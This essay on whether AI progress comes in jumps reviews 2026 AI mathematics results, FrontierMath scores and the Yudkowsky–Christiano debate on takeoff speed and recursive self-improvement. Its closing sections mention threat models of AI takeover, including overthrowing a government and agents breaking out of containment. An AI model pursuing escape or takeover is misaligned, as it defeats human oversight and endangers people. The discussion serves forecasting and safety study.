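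Mathematicians want to understand proofs as well as solve problems. Lang Fuentes (2026), in *KI löst „heiligen Gral“ der Mathematik*, asks what use a proof is if nobody understands it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the October papers, but only once they understand them. If so, 33 years' worth of solved problems may for now be much less valuable than 33 years of mathematics.

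### Records with a trend of their own

Some of the October results improved numbers that researchers had tracked for decades, so AI Impacts' method applies to them without any list of problems. One such number is ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. The work needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n*^ω for large *n*. The method taught in schools has an exponent of 3, and no method can have an exponent below 2. The best known upper bound on ω was 2.807 in 1969, 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.3713 in 2024. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a proof that ω is at most 2.25.

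From 1990 to 2024 the exponent fell by about 0.00012 a year. At that rate the new gain of 0.121 would have taken almost 1,000 years, but it took two. Measured from 1969, the average fall is 0.0079 a year and the discontinuity is about 13 years. The exponent dropped quickly in the 1970s and 1980s and then hardly moved, so the choice of baseline matters as much here as it did for AlphaFold. Even the lower estimate of 13 years is a substantial discontinuity.

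Fortnow also lists a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians had known since 1950 that three colours were not enough, and since 2018 that four were not. That step took 68 years. At the same rate, the proof for five colours would have come in 2086, so it is 60 years early. This is a crude measure, because the record moves only in whole steps and the earlier rate is based on a single interval.

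### One jump or a steeper slope

The 33-year figure depends on treating six months as one data point, but the solutions of 2026 came one after another from several developers. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic results, *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026) discusses AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that had solved nine Erdős problems by May. The top-100 solutions averaged more than one a week over the half-year, compared with less than one a year before. The half-life AI Impacts uses fell from about 100 years to about 11 months.

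The number of smaller results was growing before the famous ones arrived. One catalogue of AI contributions to open problems counts 14 by the end of 2025, 66 by the end of March 2026, 258 by mid-year and 510 by early August. The total doubled about every six weeks throughout. The catalogue went online only in July and may lack some early results, which would make the growth look faster than it was. Still, the totals fit a steep exponential trend, and a forecaster who had the figures in March could have expected hundreds of results by the summer.

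The same catalogue scores problems by how much mathematicians cared about them before they were solved. It sets the Riemann hypothesis at 100 and a typical Erdős problem at 10. AI's best result rose from 40 in May (the unit distance conjecture) to 65 in July (the Jacobian conjecture). At that rate, it would have reached 100 in October, a month before the Riemann hypothesis was actually proved. The scores are editorial judgements, so the near match in dates proves little, but it suggests that the November result continued an existing trend.

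The October release is the best candidate for a single large jump, since 26 years of progress, as measured by ProofAtlas's list, became public in one day. Part of that suddenness came from OpenAI's choice to post the whole collection together, although it had dated one of its main papers 30 September. If it had published each proof when the model found it, the record would show a steep rise over a longer period. Mathematicians outside the company still experienced a leap. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says the partial Riemann result had seemed like "complete science fiction".

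The new pace may not last. In September the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that AI was using up fruitful open problems faster than mathematicians could replace them. Anyone can invent endless questions, such as the value of some remote digit of pi, but few lead to new insights. If the remaining famous problems are much harder, or if few are left, the count will level off. The steep rise in 2026 might then look like a single step on a chart drawn in 2040.

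### Olympiads and FrontierMath

Fast progress first appeared on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, after people had translated the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold, within the normal time limit and working from the ordinary text of the problems. By early 2026 almost every leading model had reached gold-medal level on the latest olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. Olympiad problems have known solutions that a gifted student can find in a few hours, so these scores were weak evidence that models could solve problems that had resisted experts for decades.

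FrontierMath, a set of problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, is closer to research. Problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, may take specialists weeks to solve, and only the setters know the answers. The table shows the best scores at several dates.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
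| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The last score is from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). From July 2025 to March 2026, the best score rose by about 4 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 60 points would have taken more than 14 months. They took six, so the September score came about eight months early. It was also about eight months early on a scale based on the odds of a correct answer, which has no upper limit. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI revised the tier before Astra's test. Models released over the summer may also account for part of the gain.

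Scores on this test were therefore less than a year ahead of trend, while the count of solved problems was decades ahead. Both can be true of the same models because a steady rise in ability can show up as a sudden rise in pass-or-fail results, as it did on language benchmarks.

So the scores predicted the direction of change well but its size poorly. The launch notes for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of unsolved problems, from early 2026, already predicted that AI would soon solve problems no human had solved. By August, AI had solved three of its 50 problems, mostly the less interesting ones, according to Understanding AI. Nobody could have predicted from those three that AI would solve 32 of the top 100.

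### Four thousand problems at a low success rate

The number of solutions depends on how many problems a system attempts, and OpenAI had its model attempt about 4,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model made progress on 372 problems, or 9% of those it attempted, and fully solved about 234, or 6%. If OpenAI had given it only 100 similar problems, it would have fully solved about six.

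Other tests with a known number of attempts had success rates of the same order of magnitude. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, or 2.5%. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open Erdős problems with a budget of $300 each, and required every proof to be written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the other four models solved none. The problems in these sets differ in difficulty, so the rates do not form a trend, but they show that the hundreds of solutions came from a modest success rate and a very large number of attempts.

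Attempts are also cheap. Leech and colleagues put the average cost of an October result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million. No mathematician could seriously attempt thousands of problems across the whole subject. The neglect hypothesis therefore fits in the limited sense that even famous problems that many people had worked on had not received this kind of effort before 2026.

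The new effort could draw on many existing methods. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a technique from two earlier papers, one of them Sauer's own, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Mathematicians usually know the tools of their own field best, while a model that can use the tools of every field can try each one on thousands of problems. Some of the jump may be a one-off gain from combinations nobody had tried.

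Effort can't be the whole explanation, because even many attempts produce few solutions when the success rate is close to zero. The FrontierMath Erdős results suggest a recent rise in ability, since all five models had the same budget and only the newest OpenAI model solved anything. This evidence is thin, because a model with a true success rate of 4% would still fail on all 68 problems about one time in sixteen. The most famous result also doesn't fit an explanation based on mass attempts. Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's internal models, and OpenAI says its own partial result in October came from outside its standard procedure.

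Companies have mostly published their successes. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, at under $2,000 each, Willison noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. Giving the 4,000 problems to a model from early 2026, with the same budget for each, would show how much of the jump came from the number of attempts. If the older model solved 200 of them, the jump came mainly from someone deciding to try, whereas if it solved five, most of the gain came from better models.

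## What the jumps say about the speed of AI takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative abilities. People who expect a dramatic takeoff often cite AlphaGo or the mathematics results of 2026. Their claim may be about speed (how long the change will take) or abruptness (how much of the change will come in a single step that couldn't be expected from earlier trends). Steady but very rapid growth could transform the world within a few years without any jump. A large jump can also be followed by decades of little progress, as happened with the *Great Eastern*.

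### Fast and gradual takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by their length. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts lists these definitions beside a test that Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. By that test, takeoff is slow, or gradual, if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by nearly 3% a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

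A takeoff can be gradual by this test and still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a model in which AI can do any work that people do, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows a version in which human output also grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
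| 0 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 101.4 | |
| 1 | 103.0 | 4.2 | 107.2 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 12.5 | 118.6 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 37.5 | 146.8 | 23.8% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 112.6 | 225.1 | 53.3% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 337.7 | 453.6 | 101.5% |

Total output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this takeoff is gradual, even though AI goes from about 1% of the economy to three-quarters of it in five years. AI output grows exponentially throughout, with no discontinuity. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, its growth would be just as smooth, but the takeoff would count as fast.

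Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI, reached a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model. He predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

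### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff starts from the idea that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and almost as useful. Somebody should therefore build AI that is merely very powerful before anyone builds AI that is incredibly powerful, and the earlier system should already have a large effect on the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line in September 2021, in a commentary transcribed by Yudkowsky and Christiano. His objection from AlphaGo has four steps:

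1. AlphaGo contained very few new ideas compared with the AI technology that already existed.
2. It nevertheless broke the trend in Go strength.
3. A system with 19 of the 20 ideas behind a later system may therefore have much less than 95% of its abilities.
4. So the AI that comes just before a transformative one need not have a large effect on the world.

The first step is roughly right. Monte Carlo tree search dated from 2006, and other groups had already trained networks to choose Go moves. Facebook's Darkforest is close to a direct test of the third step. It had most of AlphaGo's ideas but no value network, and it was only about as strong as the best older programs. But it was still improving quickly, so the new method was visible before it took the lead.

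Yudkowsky had taken the second step in a Facebook post on 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. He wrote that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and credited the observation to AlphaGo's developers. But they had written that people thought such a win was at least a decade away, which is a forecast rather than a measured trend. The win was a decade ahead of trend only if the trend is measured from the slow years after 2012.

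The fourth step depends on how often such gaps occur and how wide they are. One counterexample would refute a rule that near-complete precursors always have near-complete abilities, but Christiano was describing a tendency. Chess supports him, since AlphaZero used nearly the same ideas as AlphaGo and landed within a few years of the trend. AlphaGo is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's other main examples, such as the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which have to be supported separately.

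Yudkowsky also had reasons for concern in 2016 besides the size of the jump. He thought AlphaGo showed that human intelligence was less complicated than people believed, and that existing algorithms were touching on its foundations. He suggested that a possible next warning sign would be a similar discontinuous jump in programming, to tasks that people had considered impossibly hard for AI. He was right that progress in Go was a sign of broader progress to come, and AI did gain this programming ability, but METR's time horizons for software and research tasks rose along a steepening trend, not in one jump.

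### AlphaGo Zero and human knowledge

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) extended the argument to the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. "Foom" is his word for a very fast takeoff driven by AI improving itself. He debated it in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to advance over decades through the accumulated work of many organisations.

The essay draws three lessons from AlphaGo Zero. First, the program became stronger after its designers discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Second, one laboratory with a simple design pulled far ahead of everyone else, whereas Hanson expected progress to require specialised parts from a whole industry. Third, programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than human players in about two years, without the kind of self-improvement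 Yudkowsky expected to drive takeoff. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

The first lesson is the strongest. Programs turned out not to need human Go knowledge, so a shortage of it could not slow them down. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that some real-world knowledge might be slow to acquire. The second lesson weakened quickly as rivals adopted the same methods. The third is mainly about speed, because the gain came over several versions and the few days of training used a great deal of computing power.

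### Hanson on narrow and broad abilities

Hanson responded to the first AlphaGo result in 2016. He accepted that a small team can sometimes make a large gain in one product, but a nation's growth is much steadier than a single firm's because it combines the work of many teams. A Go program is about as narrow as a product, while an AI that could do most economically valuable mental work would have a range closer to a nation's. Even a very large jump in Go would therefore be weak evidence of how abruptly such a general system might arrive.

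According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, Hanson said that complex systems, including living things, economies and large programs, usually improve through many small changes to their details. He thought the human brain was probably complex in the same way. In reply to the 2017 essay, he compared AlphaGo Zero to earlier general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, which also beat people at particular tasks. He argued that adding another such tool was no evidence that it was the last one needed. He asked for a dataset of software projects that would show whether some kinds of AI produce unusually large and general gains.

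Language models have since weakened part of this reply. A single network now handles hundreds of tasks, including many that its developers never specifically trained it to do, so one tool can be much more general than Hanson's examples. In 2017 he still thought human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too slow. But his expectation that broad measures would move more smoothly than narrow ones has been more accurate. Recent records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, have stayed within a few months of the trend.

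### Christiano on innovations and industries

Christiano responded to the AlphaGo example by arguing that jumps become rarer as more people and money go into a technology. In a 2021 discussion with colleagues, he and Yudkowsky agreed that they were partly arguing about whether advanced AI would resemble an innovation or an industry. An innovation can start with one clever prototype, but Christiano argued that prototypes rarely matter much until people have improved them, and by then many others have joined in. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, for example, was of little use until later designers greatly improved it. He regarded deep learning as a clear case of an industry, with increasingly predictable growth.

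He considered the atomic bomb the outer limit of what was plausible. Even then, the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and the project took a few percent or less of that country's munitions budget. Yudkowsky replied that someone could make the bomb look ordinary by choosing the right graph, such as destruction per dollar across the whole arms industry. He also doubted that investors would foresee advanced AI and smooth its arrival. Financial markets employ many people to look ahead, but he thought they had reacted late to Covid and to the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande.

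That November, Yudkowsky gave an example from a well-funded part of AI. EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games from very little practice, seemed to him to falsify Christiano's view if the reported results were true. In Christiano and Yudkowsky's transcript, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned how large the jump was.

The later milestones give Christiano mixed support. Language models attracted far more money than Go programs, and their broad scores have stayed close to trend. But dozens of laboratories had worked on protein structure prediction before AlphaFold 2, and mathematicians had worked for more than a century on some of the problems solved in 2026. So large jumps can occur on problems that many people care about, even if such problems make up a small part of the economy.

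Alexander (2022) reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### What would change AI Impacts' mind

AI Impacts reviewed about a dozen arguments for a discontinuity around the arrival of human-level AI. It found none convincing enough to outweigh the low base rate of discontinuities in technology generally, but still regards the question as open. One argument is that AlphaZero was a discontinuity, at least in the ability to play several games with the same system. AI Impacts has not investigated that claim, and it asks whether anybody had put much effort into that ability before, since a jump on a neglected measure would be less informative.

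The group says it would think discontinuities around human-level AI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity (ten or more years of progress at once) in a metric that people had already been trying to improve. Such a case would raise the observed rate of jumps and suggest that the common expectation of sudden AI progress has a sound basis, even if nobody has explained it well.

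AlexNet and the speech networks of 2011 meet the second part but probably not the first. AlphaGo meets the first part only with a favourable baseline. Two later cases come closer. One is AlphaFold 2, which made more than ten years of progress at once, measured on a logarithmic scale, in a contest that laboratories had entered for 26 years. The jump is that large only if the earlier trend excludes DeepMind's 2018 entry.

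The 2026 bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication is the better candidate. Researchers had been lowering the bound since 1969, and a single result put it more than ten years ahead of trend on either baseline. The 32 famous problems solved in six months were an even larger gain, but they came from many separate results. Both are records in mathematics, not measures of AI ability, and the models' scores on FrontierMath were only about eight months early. But a takeoff matters because of what AI does to other fields, and here AI clearly caused a jump in a field where people had worked hard.

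The condition therefore seems to be met, though more clearly for AI's effects than for its underlying abilities. The jumps warrant a modest change in expectations about takeoff speed. AI Impacts adds that one discontinuity among AI's many areas would give no particular reason to expect another at any specific point, including the arrival of human-level AI.

### Sempere's estimate for AI

Nuño Sempere used his survey of fifty technologies to estimate roughly how likely large and robust discontinuities are. He gave a technology about a 10% chance of ever having one, and those that do about a 1% chance each year. Together, these give a randomly chosen technology roughly a 1% chance over a decade. For AI he guessed 30% and 2% instead, which gives about 5.5% over a decade, but he said he had not reached these higher inputs in any principled way.

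One of his reasons was that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, but a reader objected that it had followed a known scaling law. The results of 2026 would be a better reason for raising the estimate.

Shah argued for a lower figure. Sempere had found big discontinuities in 24% of his technologies, using a looser standard than "large and robust", and Shah thought the figure for AI might be as low as 5%. First, nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, and he saw nothing comparable ahead for AI. Second, researchers had been working on AI for sixty years, so they might already have found the easiest large gains. Third, a jump near human-level ability is more specific, and therefore less likely, than a jump at some point in the technology's history. The mathematics results show that large gains were still available in a much older field, which weakens the second reason but doesn't affect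 the third.

Sempere noted that his rates might apply only while people do the research. If AI takes over that work, the history of earlier technologies becomes a much poorer guide.

### From one test to the whole economy

A jump in one ability usually has a small effect on a broad measure. Suppose an AI suddenly does all the work in a share *s* of the economy at no cost, and the people and equipment it replaces move to the remaining work in the usual proportions. Total output is then multiplied by

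1 / (1 − *s*).

If *s* is 1%, output rises by about 1%, or roughly four months of growth at the current rate. A ten-year discontinuity in world output would require an *s* of about 24%. No advance like AlphaGo or AlphaFold comes close to that, however many years of progress it represents on its own metric. AI Impacts similarly argues, more generally, that an advance that could transform the economy should also show up as a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

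Yudkowsky agrees that world output is hard to move. It is the sum of a huge number of activities, many of which depend on one another, and laws and institutions also delay new technology. But he thinks this makes output a poor warning signal, because he expects it to stay near its trend until an AI can act without going through the ordinary economy. In one of his examples, the 2020 version of AlphaFold was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure, unlike the 2018 version. He thinks neither version had much effect on the wider world, because designing a vaccine was no longer the slow part of getting one to patients.

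An economy-wide average can therefore hide a real jump in one ability, but the rest of the economy also limits the jump's immediate damage or benefit. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires an ability whose effects can spread without waiting for the rest of the economy. AI research is the obvious candidate, because getting better at it can speed up progress in every other ability. Christiano accepted this in 2021, saying that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way AlphaZero did.

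### AI that improves AI

Feedback of this kind need not begin with a jump. In a simple model that a reader of the 2021 debate proposed, AI's ability *q* grows at a rate of

*h* + *rq*,

where *h* is the contribution of human researchers and *rq* is the contribution of AI itself. At first *q* rises in nearly a straight line, and later it grows exponentially. The two contributions are equal when *q* reaches *h*/*r*, a level that people alone would have needed 1/*r* years to reach. Afterwards AI multiplies its own ability by about 2.7 every 1/*r* years. The pace just after AI takes over is therefore similar to the pace just before. Christiano thought this was true of more realistic models as well, because if self-improvement were much faster than human research, it would have taken over earlier.

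Yudkowsky compares AI improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement makes possible *k* further improvements on average. If *k* is below 1, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1 / (1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. If *k* is above 1, the total has no limit. A small, continuous change in *k* can therefore produce an enormous change in the total. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely become strong enough to dominate the world, so the claim that this one will needs special evidence.

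Historical milestones such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold did no AI research, so their jumps provide no evidence about the value of *k*. Direct measurements began only recently. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites a METR assessment that found Anthropic's rate of progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled in a year, mostly because of the company's use of AI. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

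In 2021 Christiano had expected progress to become about twice as fast by the time AI was doing most of the research, with AI efficiency doubling every six months instead of every year. After that he expected each doubling to take less time than the last. If each took 20% less time, for example, the total time for any number of doublings would never exceed

6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months.

Physical limits would stop the doublings long before their number became infinite, but even the first ten would take only about 27 months and multiply efficiency a thousandfold. Someone who knew the pattern would not be surprised by any single step. AI Impacts likewise notes that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, although it could look much like one.

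### What the mathematics results changed

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is one of the people whose forecasts moved most in 2026. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was probably most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, mainly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. An OpenAI model, for example, had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

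Patel tries to connect a narrow success to a broad one. In mathematics, AI has been best at well-defined problems, which it works on very persistently, using ideas from many neighbouring fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find important new areas of study. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research, where companies want methods that improve models and care little about theory for its own sake.

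Mathematics is better evidence about takeoff than Go was, because the work is closer to research. Test scores rose fairly steadily while the number of solved problems rose suddenly, which suggests how research could appear to take off suddenly. If AI research has similar thresholds, tests of research skill may give little warning of a large change in output.

AI research differs from proving theorems in two important ways, however. A proof attempt takes little computing power, whereas testing a new way of training large models can take a great deal. A computer can also check a proof, but some AI research, such as designing new tests of AI, is hard to judge automatically. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still rejects the idea that current models could automate all office work, because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job. The forecast depends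 on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two other forecasters disagree widely about how much the same feedback loop will matter. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

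They disagree mainly about whether better software can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of computing power and real-world data is roughly fixed. The explosion Erdil describes, perhaps ten years of progress in six months, would require this feedback loop to continue through many tenfold improvements. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make that likely. No result in Go, protein structure or mathematics can settle the disagreement, because none of them measured how research output changes when the computing budget stays fixed.

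Christiano's forecast has become much more urgent. According to Forbes Australia, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that without a slowdown, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He therefore favours pausing work on better frontier AI methods until security and alignment catch up.

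This warning is about speed, not abruptness, so it doesn't support Yudkowsky's side of the argument. Christiano had always said that a gradual takeoff could be dangerous. His main error was in the timing. In late 2021 he expected that within five years AI would manage only crude versions of tasks such as proving theorems, and would not reach human level. Just before that period ended, internal models at Anthropic helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

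A gradual takeoff was supposed to give people warnings and time to respond. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the warnings have come. Twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Aaronson traces the first signs to AlphaGo and sees a rapid acceleration in the summer and autumn of 2026. Yudkowsky doubted in 2021 that such signs would lead to an adequate response, citing how slowly governments had acted on Covid even though its waves were fairly predictable.
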